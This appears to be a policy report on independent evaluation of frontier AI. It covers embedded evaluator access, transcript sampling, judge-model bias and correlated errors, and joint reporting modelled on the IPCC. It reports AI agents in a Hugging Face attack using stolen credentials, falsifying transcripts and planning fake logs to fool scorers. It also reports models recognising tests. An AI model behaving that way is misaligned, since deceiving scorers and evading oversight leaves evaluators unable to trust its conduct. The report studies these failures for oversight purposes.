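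Different terms are easier to defend because the four organisations do different work. For example, METR needs access to a training run, while Transluce needs OpenAI's test materials. But the differences make it harder for readers to know what "embedded" means, since it covers both a six-week review of selected tests and four months of work on training and internal use.

OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. The lack of standards is a good reason to begin with a pilot. But the September letter had already set out evaluators' minimum conditions, and OpenAI could have explained which it rejected and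 why.

Security is a stronger argument for caution, since criminals could use a stolen model without OpenAI's safeguards. But it applies mainly to copying models, code and data. It is a much weaker reason for requiring OpenAI's approval for an interview, particularly with evaluators who have already passed its security checks and agreed to confidentiality.

OpenAI linked the pilots to the White House accord it signed in September, in which it agreed to independent assessment. Mowshowitz thinks they plausibly meet that commitment, but notes that OpenAI did not mention Altman's stronger pledge. He worries that the company is retreating from that pledge, but hopes the pilots will be a step towards it. There is some evidence for his hope, since Transluce and OpenAI intend to carry out a more complete assessment in early 2027 with broader and deeper access, although they have not settled the details.

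Three former OpenAI safety employees are less optimistic. After the company dismissed them, they said they were worried that it was backing away from embedded evaluation. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two of the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack. After the November announcement, he called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back".

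Boise State Public Radio's account of the dismissals includes neither OpenAI's reasons nor the employees' explanation, so it is not evidence that OpenAI punished them for supporting outside evaluators. Korbak may resent OpenAI for firing him, but he also knows more than most critics about how it treats investigators. He is right, based on the published terms, that the pilots fall short of employee-level access, but it is much less certain that OpenAI intends to abandon the promise.

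The dismissals could affect the evaluators' work, whatever the reasons behind the dismissals. Evaluators rely on employees to tell them where to look, and employees may be less willing to help if they think they could lose their jobs for it. OpenAI could reduce that fear by promising not to punish anyone for speaking honestly to an evaluator, and by letting the board committee hear complaints that the company has broken that promise.

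### Why access is not enough

An evaluator could get all the access it asked for and still not learn whether a model is safe. The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) summarizes the problem well. Access lets an evaluator collect evidence, but readers still need to know what the evaluator examined and how strongly the results support its conclusion.

This problem is serious because the science of evaluation is weak. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says it is very difficult to ensure that results are informative much beyond the particular settings in which researchers test a model. Anka Reuel adds that there are more sources of variation when researchers test a whole system instead of a single model, and more still when they test several agents working together. Embedded evaluators will often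 be studying these more complicated cases.

They will also have far more material than they can read. Apollo's six people have about 500 working days between them over four months, a large improvement on the maximum of 18 days on site for the three Hugging Face investigators. But if a team of that size spent half its time reading transcripts, at ten minutes each, it would get through only about 12,000 in 17 weeks of 40 hours.

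If the team picks *n* transcripts at random and finds no serious misbehaviour, it can be 95% confident that the true rate is below roughly

3 / *n*

With 12,000 transcripts, the limit is 0.025%, or one in 4,000. At that rate, a training run with 10 million transcripts could still contain up to 2,500 cases. The calculation assumes that the readers recognise misbehaviour whenever they see it, which may not be true if the model is trying to hide it.

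If the developer selects the 12,000 transcripts, the formula doesn't apply. The evaluator would know only that the selected transcripts looked clean, however many it read. Krell has seen the same problem in security audits of large organisations, where auditors find real faults in the areas they have time to check and people treat the rest as safe.

It would be better for the evaluator to search for suspicious transcripts first, which is the quickest way to find serious cases, and then read a random sample of the rest to estimate how many the search missed. The evaluator needs to control both the search and the sampling, and to know the total number of transcripts. METR's freedom to set its own priorities within OpenAI's largest run could allow this if the records are complete.

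Evaluators also need to be able to test explanations for a model's behaviour. If a model behaves badly in a few transcripts, METR might suspect that a particular reward caused it. It could compare versions of the model from before and after that reward took effect, or change the prompt and see whether the behaviour persists. A team that could only read documents might find the same transcripts but be unable to tell whether they showed a lasting tendency or an unusual situation.

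None of this requires the evaluator to publish trade secrets. A report could state how many transcripts the evaluator examined, how it chose them, what misbehaviour it looked for and what result would have changed its conclusion. It could describe a secret training method in general terms. If the developer also removed the sample size or selection method, readers would have little reason to trust a reassuring result, however much access the evaluator had.

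Coverage up to late November 2026 mentions no published results from any of the pilots, so it is too early to judge them by their findings. Transluce's six-week pilot will end around mid-January 2027, and it plans to use AEF-1 to document the conditions it worked under when it reports. Its list of the access it requested but OpenAI refused should show how much the restrictions mattered in practice.

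## Can an evaluation be independent when AI models do part of the judging?

An embedded evaluator with millions of transcripts can read only a small fraction of them, so it will usually use an AI model to review the rest. If the developer being assessed made that model, the evaluator depends on the developer in a way that rules on ownership, payment and editorial control don't cover.

### What evaluators delegate

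A judge model is an AI model that scores or analyses another model's output. Evaluators can mark a multiple-choice test with an answer key, but not a long answer about making a weapon. For long answers like that, they give a judge model marking instructions and have it score the answer or pick the better of two. Evaluators also use models to write test scenarios and play the user. When Anthropic tested OpenAI's models in 2025, Claude Opus 4 did all of these jobs, and it was also one of the models Anthropic was comparing.

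An outside evaluator may end up in a similar position because the best judges tend to be frontier models. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared judges on 400 pairs of answers from RewardBench, a test in which one answer in each pair is known to be better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 picked the better answer 92% of the time on average, compared with 66% for five small open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. An evaluator inside OpenAI probably can't send the company's confidential transcripts to Anthropic's servers either, so it may have to choose between OpenAI's model and a weaker one it can run itself.

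### Do judges favour their own answers?

Self-preference bias is a judge model's tendency to rate its own output above other text that people consider equally good. Panickssery and colleagues reported early evidence of it in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), using summaries of news articles. All three models they tested could pick out their own writing more than half the time. When the researchers trained models to get better or worse at recognising their own writing, self-preference changed linearly with recognition. This suggests that models favour some text because they recognise it as their own.

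A strong model may also prefer its own answers because they are better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) examined this possibility and criticised earlier studies for drawing the judges and the models they judged from the same pool. As a result, each judge assessed a different set of other models, which made it hard to tell bias from a difference in quality.

Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, dealt with this by having every judge mark the same answers. One judge from each of four open-weight model families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) chose between pairs of answers to 194 prompts. The pairs covered all six pairings of the families, each shown in both orders, which gave 9,312 judgments in total. Judges never marked their own answers, but they did mark answers from another model in their family.

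Awuni and colleagues compared how judges from four model families treated the same family's answers. Qwen and Yi each got 7.6 percentage points more support from their own family's judge than from the others, and the average across the four families was 6.7 points (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 8.4). Comparing a judge's support for its own family's answers with its support for other families' answers is less reliable, because the result also depends on the quality of the answers. Qwen's answers were the best overall and Yi's were the worst, so on that measure the Qwen judge seemed strongly biased, with a gap of 16 points, while the Yi judge seemed to have no bias.

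Adjusting for human readers' preferences did not reduce this effect. Familiarity may explain much of it, because text from a judge's own model family is more predictable to that judge. Adjusting for predictability cut the estimated effect by 61%. A judge could therefore favour its own family without identifying which model wrote the text. In a test on medical answers, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the bias. Qwen's answers came first in fewer than 1% of judgments in that test, but the Qwen judge still ranked them higher than the other judges did.

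Researchers disagree about how strongly AI judges favour their own answers. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) point out that a model that gets a question wrong may also be bad at marking answers to it, and could pick its own wrong answer by guessing. They reran four earlier studies with a control, replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to see whether the judge would favour that one too.

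Models' apparent bias towards their own answers often shrank when compared with how they judged other models' wrong answers. On a reading test, Llama 4 Scout favoured its own wrong answers with a probability of 35.3%, only 6.5 points more than for other models' wrong answers. The apparent bias of a small Qwen model disappeared. On a test of general helpfulness, however, Gemma 2 9B still favoured its own inferior answers by 22.9 points. About half of the earlier results remained statistically significant. The paper's abstract and introduction define its headline figure of 89.6% differently, so the individual results are a better guide to the size of the bias.

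The bias also varies between models and tasks. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), which studied models that handle images as well as text, found some self-preference in every judge, but much more in Gemini 2.5 Pro than in GPT-4o. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child-safety risks, found no strong pattern of judges being lenient towards failures by models from their own family, except for Gemini 3.1 Pro when it judged alone. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also the least stable judge and agreed least with human markers.

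*CAREBench* is the closest of these studies to a safety evaluation, and its result is fairly reassuring. Most of the others measure which of two answers a judge chooses, so a bias of 6.7 points there doesn't mean a judge would miss 6.7% of a related model's dangerous answers.

### When judges make the same mistakes

An evaluator can avoid direct self-preference by choosing a judge from another developer, but that judge may still overlook the same problems as the model under test. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) found that judges favour models that behave similarly to themselves, and that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable.

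Shared mistakes also make agreement between judges less informative. Suppose two judges each make an error with probability *p*, and their errors have a correlation of *r*. The probability that both are wrong about the same answer is

*p*² + *r* *p*(1 − *p*)

The first term is the chance that independent judges would both be wrong, and the second is the extra chance from shared mistakes. If each judge is wrong 10% of the time, both are wrong 1% of the time at *r* = 0 and 5.5% of the time at *r* = 0.5. When both judges agree on a yes-or-no verdict, the chance that it is wrong is about 1.2% at *r* = 0 and 6% at *r* = 0.5, compared with 10% for a single judge.

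Hossain and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.56 between the errors of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on RewardBench. At an error rate of 8%, that correlation implies that two of them will both be wrong about 4.8% of the time, roughly seven times as often as independent judges would be. The researchers found that this happened 7.7 times as often. Frontier judges from different developers shared about as many errors as judges from the same developer, so using several companies' models didn't solve the problem.

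The number of independent judges that *n* judges are worth is roughly

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

By this measure, the three frontier judges provide as much information as 1.4 independent ones. Adding more judges with the same correlation cannot raise that number above 1/*r*, or about 1.8.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found a similar problem with nine judges from seven model families. The judges had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli compared their votes with the majority view of 100 people. The nine judges were worth 2.2 independent ones. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, against 71.8% for the best single judge. When all nine agreed, they were wrong on 29 of 319 items.

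Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, so some of these "errors" may be reasonable answers to ambiguous questions. Human annotators' errors on the same task also overlapped, though less, with an effective number of 5.8. But difficulty explained only a small part of the judges' shared errors. More sophisticated ways of combining the judges' votes recovered at most 11% of the lost accuracy.

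Evaluators can also get misleading statistical results if they treat every vote as a separate observation. If ten judges each vote on the same 100 pairs of answers, they cast 1,000 votes, but the sample is still only 100 pairs. In up to 28% of the comparisons that Hossain and colleagues ran, counting votes made one set of answers look significantly better than the other, while counting pairs did not.

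### AI agents as investigators

Wijk and colleagues, the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, had six days to review about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They delegated much of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents often managed other agents and produced well over a thousand pages of findings. OpenAI allowed unusually heavy use of the model and switched off cyber safeguards that had been interfering with the work. About 5% of the agents involved in the attack had also run on GPT-5.6 Sol.

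The investigators had little choice but to rely on AI, and they openly reported its faults. One AI analyst left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-sounding description, and the AI analyst's account didn't make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators had a second AI analyst review the incident, and it suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too concerning.

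These faults affect some of the published figures. The AI search missed several cases of falsified records that the investigators knew about, so the true share of affected transcripts is probably higher than the published 7%. By a strict definition, at least 20% of agents were interested in tampering with their transcripts. Earlier estimates were around 50%, using looser criteria that included some other ways of tampering with the scorer.

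Wijk and colleagues also couldn't rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied to them. They saw no specific case of this, but the model had cooperated with other agents in the attack, and reading about that cooperation might have made it more likely to protect those agents. Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript analysis, half-jokingly called the work a "slop-vestigation" and noted that the AI analysts were about as capable as the agents they studied.

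The parts of the report that the investigators could check directly, such as which agent sent a particular message, deserve more trust than the descriptions of what agents were thinking. Those descriptions rely more on AI summaries, which the investigators warned might be too charitable. The investigators believed that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but nobody could have read so much in the time available.

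### Claude's share of Anthropic's research

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude does. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that the index uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3, Claude does large chunks of work under close human direction. At AL4, it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic rated 26% of the work at AL4 in August, up from less than 1% in February, and more than 90% at AL3 or above.

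Anthropic says it used its own models to make the ratings. It also acknowledged the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. The index matters for safety because a company whose models do most of its research could make progress faster than people can supervise it, but the index doesn't measure danger directly.

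The boundary between AL3 and AL4 is a matter of judgement, and a small bias there could change the headline figure. If Claude wrongly rated one in ten AL3 tasks as AL4 and made no other mistakes, the true August share would be about 19%. The February figure is some evidence against a bias that large, because Claude would probably have reported more than 1% then, unless very little of the work had reached AL3. People outside Anthropic could check for this bias by rating a random sample of tasks from both months without seeing Claude's ratings.

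Raj reports that Anthropic's automated monitoring system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts of agents' work a week and sends about 50 of the highest-priority cases, or about one in 2,000, to human reviewers. If the system ranks a serious case too low, reviewers may not see it.

### Models that recognise a test

Even a perfect judge can assess only the behaviour it sees, and a model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. This ability to recognise a test is called evaluation awareness, and GPT-5.5 seemed to show it in Apollo Research's tests.

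Suppose a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test, but misbehaves in 10% of other cases, whether tests or real work. An evaluator will measure a rate of 5% if the model recognises half of the tests, and 1% if it recognises 90% of them. The developer, a nonprofit and a government institute would all get the same low figure from tests that were equally easy to recognise, and readers might mistake their agreement for strong evidence.

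The agents that attacked Hugging Face recognised that they were being tested, and some considered manipulating the transcripts of their actions. Many had impossible tasks in ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, and they mistakenly believed there was an automatic scorer because they had read the research paper about the test. One considered leaving a clean, fake log for the evaluator to collect, reasoning that the "scorer may prioritize it". In the cases Wijk and colleagues saw, agents that reasoned about manipulating transcripts always wanted to trick the automated scorer, not people.

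Readers need to know how an AI judge works before they can trust its scores, but a model that reads the same description may learn how to get high scores from it. An evaluator could publish the judge's identity and error rates while keeping its exact instructions and some of its checks private. It could also compare test results with records of ordinary use, where there are fewer signs of a test, and report how often the model's reasoning mentioned being tested.

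### How well do the remedies work?

Using judges from several developers is a sensible protection against one company's self-preference. The choice of judges can matter a great deal. In Awuni and colleagues' study, changing the mix altered 18.5% of the results compared with a panel that gave each model family equal weight. But a mixed panel doesn't necessarily make better decisions. Hossain and colleagues tested several combinations on RewardBench and on 300 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset built for safety training.

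| Judges | Worth in independent judges (RewardBench) | Majority vote correct (RewardBench) | Majority vote correct (PKU-SafeRLHF) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open-weight models | 2.8 | 70.5% | 69.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 1.4 | 93.3% | 68.0% |
| Those three and three Gemini models | 1.9 | 90.0% | 67.3% |
| All eleven models | 3.8 | 91.5% | 71.3% |

On RewardBench, the three frontier judges did best even though they shared the most errors, because each was so accurate. On the safety dataset, they did slightly worse than the small models. The mixed panel beat the frontier judges there by only ten answers, which could be chance. A judge that does well on general questions may therefore not do well on safety, so an evaluator needs to test it on the kind of material it will mark.

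Reversing the order of the answers is an easy way to check for another kind of error. In Awuni and colleagues' experiment, judges chose a different winner 55.4% of the time when two answers swapped places. Averaging the two verdicts cancels a preference for whichever answer comes first, but it turns many comparisons into ties.

Human checks are harder to replace. Kohli cites a 2025 proof by Dorner and colleagues that when a judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no method of correcting its bias can reduce the number of trusted labels needed by more than half. This will often be the case in frontier evaluations, because the model under test may be the most capable one available. People are imperfect judges too. Awuni and colleagues asked three researchers to compare 400 pairs of answers, excluded one researcher under quality rules set in advance, and found that the other two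 agreed on only 266 pairs.

The sample also has to include cases on which the judges agree. If two judges each make errors in 10% of 10,000 transcripts and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, they will disagree on about 900 transcripts and both be wrong on about 550. People who read only the disputed transcripts would miss all of the shared errors.

Published agreement rates help readers only if they show what kind of mistakes the judge makes. When 99% of transcripts are harmless, a judge that calls everything harmless will agree with people 99% of the time. Researchers often use Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

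κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

On *CAREBench*, a panel that gave its three judges equal weight scored 0.50 for agreement with human markers, on a scale where a useless judge would score 0 and perfect agreement would score 1. A panel with adjusted weights did better.

Kappa can still hide the errors that matter most for safety. Suppose a judge correctly flags 100 harmful transcripts out of 10,000 and clears the other 9,900. People then read a random 300 of the cleared transcripts and find three harmful ones. This suggests that the judge missed about 99 harmful transcripts, about half of all the harmful ones, even though its agreement with people would be 99% and its kappa about 0.66. Because the sample is so small, the number missed could plausibly be from about 20 to 290. The evaluator would need to publish that range with the agreement rate or have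 people read more of the cleared transcripts.

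## What can go wrong when a shared body issues the evaluation?

The difficulties of outside evaluation, such as restricted access and unreliable AI judges, give a developer a good case for continuing to issue the report itself. Sharing the report among several organisations also creates new problems.

### The case for the developer

The developer knows its model in depth, as the Frontier Model Forum points out. Its staff watched the model change during training and know which tools it handles well. Testers without that knowledge can underestimate a model, as may have happened when outsiders tested o1 and o3.

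A developer can also act on a finding at once. If a test shows that a half-trained model will help with cyberattacks, the company can stop the training run or cut off its own staff's access. An outside body has to persuade someone at the company to do it.

A developer is answerable for an evaluation it signs, but it could deflect blame if a shared body signed instead. When critics accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards it had promised, they could hold the company to its own published framework. If a committee had approved the release, OpenAI could have said it had relied on the committee.

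These are strong reasons for developers to test their models and publish the results, but weaker reasons for them to be the only ones issuing reports. A developer's knowledge helps readers only if the developer shares it. Developers also don't always act quickly. OpenAI's staff noticed agents reaching the internet weeks before the attack on Hugging Face and let the test continue. It is also hard to hold a company to a signed statement if no outsider can show that the statement was wrong.

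### How a veto weakens a report

Suppose four organisations issue a report together and each must approve every sentence. If each approves an unwelcome sentence with probability 0.8, independently of the others, the sentence survives with probability

0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41

So the sentence will probably be cut, even though each member would probably have accepted it. If the draft has ten such unwelcome sentences and ten reassuring ones that nobody minds, the published report will contain about four of the unwelcome ones and all ten reassuring ones. Every sentence may be true, but the share of bad news will have fallen from 50% to 29%.

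Members who have read the same evidence will tend to agree, which reduces the problem. If all four always voted the same way, they would keep the sentence 80% of the time. The voting rule also makes a large difference, as the table shows for members who decide independently.

| Rule | Survival with 4 members | Survival with 10 members |
|---|---|---|
| Every member must approve the sentence | 41% | 11% |
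| Two-thirds must approve it | 82% | 88% |
| It stays unless two-thirds vote to change it | 97% | 99.9% |

In *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) propose that independent experts write the panel's report and that a council of 40 governments be able to change the text only by a two-thirds vote. The council could still refuse to approve the whole report, so experts might soften a sentence that they expected the council to object to.

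Real negotiators can also reword a sentence instead of deleting it. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for the world's governments, has done this for more than 30 years.

### What happens to sentences at the climate panel

IPCC scientists write long reports and a shorter summary for policymakers. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 24–28 February 2025* (2025) describes three rounds of review by experts and governments, after which governments approve the summary line by line.

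De Pryck's *Governmental Approval* describes how disputes over a sentence are handled. Delegates object in the main session, and the scientists defend the sentence or suggest new wording. If a few countries are still unhappy, they may meet with the scientists at the back of the room. A wider dispute goes to a separate meeting led by one delegate from a developed country and one from a developing country. If that fails, the summary can record the disagreement in a footnote, or governments can agree to delete the sentence.

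The scientists also have some power, because changing a statement without their consent would expose the panel to severe criticism. Governments once came close to deleting a paragraph on climate justice, but became more cooperative when its authors threatened to resign.

The best evidence on dilution comes from *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (Mach, Freeman and colleagues, 2016), which compared drafts and final versions of eight summaries. All eight grew during government review, by 17% to 53%. In the one summary studied change by change, scientists made 598 of the 886 revisions before the governments met, mostly to improve clarity, rigour and explanation.

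The exceptions were politically sensitive. In a summary on cutting emissions, governments cut a section on international cooperation from 677 words to 233 and removed three figures that grouped countries' emissions by region or income. In another summary, they removed a box on material relevant to the UN climate treaty.

Word counts are a rough measure of dilution, since a passage can also grow when someone adds caveats. Mach and colleagues themselves classified the purposes of the changes, in the summary they knew best, and one of them had been part of the panel's leadership. Their comparison starts with the draft that governments received, so it can't detect anything the scientists had already left out to avoid a dispute. De Pryck thinks such self-censorship may occur. *Defogging Climate Change Communication*, which draws on a lead author's experience, also suggests that critical comments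 may lead writers to avoid clear statements.

Other evidence is mixed on whether requiring governments to agree weakens the panel's summaries. Inside Climate News' *Corporate Interests ‘Watered Down’ the Latest IPCC Climate Report, Investigations Find* relays press reports that countries producing fossil fuels and meat weakened the 2023 summary, which needed the agreement of all 195 nations. But in 2013, China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil opposed references to cumulative carbon emissions, the basis of the idea that the world has a fixed "carbon budget". According to *Changing climate change*, governments still approved that part of the summary, though it was reportedly the last part they approved. *What Can Be Learned from Experience with Scientific Advisory Committees* describes the panel's message as increasingly alarmist.

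Consensus therefore weakens findings most when they affect a member's own interests. A joint AI body could probably agree that models are getting better at cyberattacks, but would find it much harder to agree that one member's model was the most dangerous.

Governments can also approve a report without endorsing everything in it. After approving a 2018 report on global warming of 1.5°C, the United States stated for the record that its approval did not mean it endorsed all the findings. Still, approval gives a summary political weight, and campaigners have used the summaries as evidence in climate lawsuits.

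### How the International AI Safety Report handles disagreement

The International AI Safety Report reviews research on the abilities and risks of advanced AI. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominate experts to advise on it, but none has a veto. The rules in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) have the chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, try to reach consensus and then decide the wording himself. Advisers who still disagree can have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix. The contents page of *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) lists a one-page section called "Differing views".

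In the second International AI Safety Report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) say the writers had full discretion over the content and the advisers gave only technical feedback. This protects unwelcome findings much better than the IPCC's procedure does, but governments are less committed to the result. The report says it doesn't necessarily represent the views of any government that supported it. The interim report's panel included someone from the US Department of Commerce, but the 2026 list of nominating countries omits the United States.

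Both bodies review existing research and avoid recommending policies. A joint evaluation of an unreleased model would be harder to agree on, because a single sentence could cost one company a great deal of money.

### A new single source

A shared body can recreate the problem it was meant to solve if it becomes the only evaluator that governments and journalists listen to, because its choice of tests will then shape what people believe about a model.

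A shared body's mistakes will carry the authority of all its members. In 2007 an IPCC report wrongly predicted that the Himalayas would lose all their glaciers within about 25 years. Readers trusted the claim partly because so many scientists and governments stood behind the report. The error later helped prompt changes to the panel's procedures.

Shared bodies may favour tests that are easy to agree on. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that automated scoring can lead evaluators to test what a machine can mark rather than what they want to know. If ten institutes adopted the same automated tests, their results would be comparable, but they could all miss the same danger.

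Whoever supports the body may influence it too. The International AI Safety Report's secretariat includes staff from AISI, which tests models itself and so has an interest in how the report treats evaluation. The UK government (2025) said it would provide the secretariat until participating countries agreed on a long-term international home. Bengio, the report's chair, says he made sure the government agreed to the writers' complete independence. That is a useful protection, but readers must largely trust him and the government to honour it.

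The body could reduce these risks by publishing its methods, changing its tests regularly and paying rivals to look for mistakes. Pooled funding would make it less dependent on one funder, but it could still favor a test that every funder likes.

### Delay and scarce staff

A shared body needs time to agree on its text. Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2023) reports that delegates approving the IPCC's 2023 summary worked until 2 am on the Thursday of the session, even though much of the text came word for word from the panel's earlier reports.

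AI evaluators need to publish quickly because models are improving fast. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, it would grow to about 2.4 times its starting value during a six-month delay. A careful joint report delayed that long could mislead readers about the models then on sale, even if it accurately described the model it tested.

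A shared body could set a publication date in advance and report what its members had and hadn't agreed on by then. It could also issue urgent warnings separately. Morse and colleagues would let working groups publish preliminary drafts before the main expert committee has considered them. A draft may contain mistakes, but when the danger is serious, publishing it is probably better than waiting.

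Evaluators may have more trouble finding qualified staff than finding time, because so few people have the skills they need. Four evaluators that pooled their biologists could avoid running the same test four times. But if the shared body hired most of the qualified people, hardly anyone would be left to check its work.

According to AISI, France's AI institute suggests stretching limited resources by first working out which results would change a decision, then starting with light tests and going deeper only if they find something. The Forum similarly suggests replicating results that are surprising or close to a danger threshold. This makes sense as long as the developer doesn't decide what counts as close.

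### Secrets and hazardous details

A body that tests several companies' unreleased models will hold secrets from all of them. Suppose any evaluator has a 2% chance of a serious theft each year. If four evaluators each hold one company's secrets, there is about an 8% chance of at least one theft, but each theft exposes only one company. If one body holds all four companies' secrets, there is a 2% chance of a theft that exposes all four. The expected number of companies exposed is 0.08 a year in both cases, but all four are much more likely to be exposed in the same year if one body holds their secrets.

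A shared body could spend more on security than four small evaluators. It could also leave the most sensitive files on the developers' own systems, but developers could then more easily see what the evaluators were reading.

Some findings are too dangerous to publish in full, whoever issues them. For example, a detailed account of how a model helped design a pathogen could help an attacker. A shared body may find it harder to decide what to publish because its members may have different secrecy rules. Even the International AI Safety Report's commitment to an open process is subject to governments' confidentiality and security classification. If every member can withhold details, the public version will contain only what the most secretive member allows.

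The body could publish its conclusion, say how confident it is and state that it has withheld evidence. Experts who were cleared to see that evidence and had not worked on the evaluation could then check whether it supports the conclusion, but other readers would still have to trust the experts.

### When competitors sit at the same table

Competition law in the United States and the European Union forbids companies from making certain agreements that restrict competition. Developers on a joint evaluation board would risk violating it if they discussed release dates or prices. Even an agreement not to release models above some danger score could raise legal questions, because competitors would be agreeing to hold back products.

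In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million after German carmakers used technical meetings to agree not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum. AI developers could likewise use a shared safety standard to avoid competing on safety.

It would be much less risky for an independent body to collect information from each company and keep it from the others, as METR did when it wrote separate private reports. Each developer would then decide for itself about release. This wouldn't settle whether developers may agree on a common danger threshold, so they would still need legal advice or guidance from competition authorities. Government institutes could set the threshold so that the companies don't negotiate it with one another.

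### Who answers for a mistake?

If four organisations jointly report that a model is safe and the model then helps someone cause a disaster, each can say that another was responsible for the relevant test, and the developer can say that it relied on all of them.

Shared blame can also make an evaluation less careful. Suppose an extra check costs $1 million and has a 20% chance of preventing an error that would cost the issuer $10 million. A single issuer should pay for the check, because it prevents an average loss of $2 million. A member of a joint body that would bear only a quarter of the loss expects to save $500,000, so it has no financial reason to pay for the check alone. The members could split the cost, but one would have to propose it and the others would have to agree.

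The International AI Safety Report gives its chair ultimate responsibility, although it says it doesn't necessarily represent his views. A joint evaluation could similarly name a lead for each test. The body should be responsible for its findings, and the developer for its decision to release the model. That division is less clear when the company has to approve the evidence, as METR accepted for non-public facts in its Frontier Risk Report. If a developer removes a fact that would have changed the conclusion, readers can't fairly blame the evaluator alone.

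### Ways to share the work without a single voice

Evaluators can cooperate without agreeing on every word. Four designs would help, and a body could combine them.

| Design | Main benefit | Problems it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Several evaluators report separately | No evaluator can veto another's finding | Duplicated work, more holders of secrets, conflicting results |
| Each member signs its own section | Readers know who answers for each test | A diluted summary, delay if all sections appear together |
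| Members publish their dissent | Readers can see an objection that lost the vote | Shared tests and funders, reluctance to disagree openly |
| The developer publishes a reply | The company can correct errors without controlling the text | Claims that outsiders can't check, restricted access |

Separate reports are the best protection against a shared blind spot. The Frontier Model Forum agrees that confidence should rise when independent assessors reach similar conclusions by different methods. If three evaluators each miss a serious fault 30% of the time, and their errors are independent, all three will miss it only 2.7% of the time. But if each also wrongly flags 10% of safe models, at least one of them will flag a safe model 27% of the time. Developers would learn to dismiss a lone warning, and could quote the most favorable report.

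Signed sections would keep the tests together in one document. The summary would still be a problem, because most people read it first and members have the most reason to fight over it. The climate panel has the same problem, and De Pryck notes that some researchers want to give more attention to the underlying chapters and technical summaries, where governments are less likely to have toned down the language. An AI body could leave out the common verdict and print each member's main finding, in that member's own words, on the first page.

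Publishing dissent helps only if members are willing and able to dissent. IPCC delegates can have their objections recorded in the summary, but they are reluctant to be named there and usually ask to put their reservations in the minutes instead. Making every member's vote public would remove that choice, though it might also make a small institute afraid to vote against a powerful government. A single member's veto can also keep dissent out of a report. Morse and colleagues would let industry and civil society councils add footnotes to the UN report, but only if all the members of a council agreed. If a council had ten members who each agreed independently with probability 0.8, it would agree on a footnote about 11% of the time.

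Letting the developer reply would give it a fair chance to point out mistakes or describe a fix. The evaluator should set a deadline, so that the developer can't delay the report by not answering, and should be able to add a short response of its own. A reply that relies on secret evidence deserves less weight, because the developer could have let the evaluator examine that evidence.

All four designs depend on developers letting evaluators see what they need. If a company refuses to share its training records, three separate reports will have the same gap as one joint report.

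## What do laws and agreements require?

A law can force a developer to hand over its training records, a power that evaluators lack. By December 2026, the European Union and three American states had passed laws on the safety of frontier models, and six companies had signed a voluntary accord at the White House. Whether readers learn more because of these rules depends largely on if the rules call for a compliance audit or a test of the model.

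### Auditing the company or testing the model

A compliance audit checks whether a company followed the law and its own published policies. Suppose a developer's framework says that it will give each new model 40 hacking challenges and add safeguards if the model solves more than 80% of them. If the model solved 60%, the company would pass the audit as long as it ran all 40, counted correctly and got the right people to approve the release. An evaluator who tested the model afresh might give it better tools and find that it solved 90%. Even an excellent auditor could miss this, because the framework doesn't say which tools to use.

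A compliance audit can find things that a new test can't, such as executives overruling the safety team or staff skipping a test because it was late. The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute was about whether OpenAI had followed its own framework, so an auditor with the company's records could have helped settle it. But an audit would probably not have helped readers who saw o3 and o1 tie on the easier virology test, since OpenAI had disclosed which version it used.

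### Illinois and its annual audit

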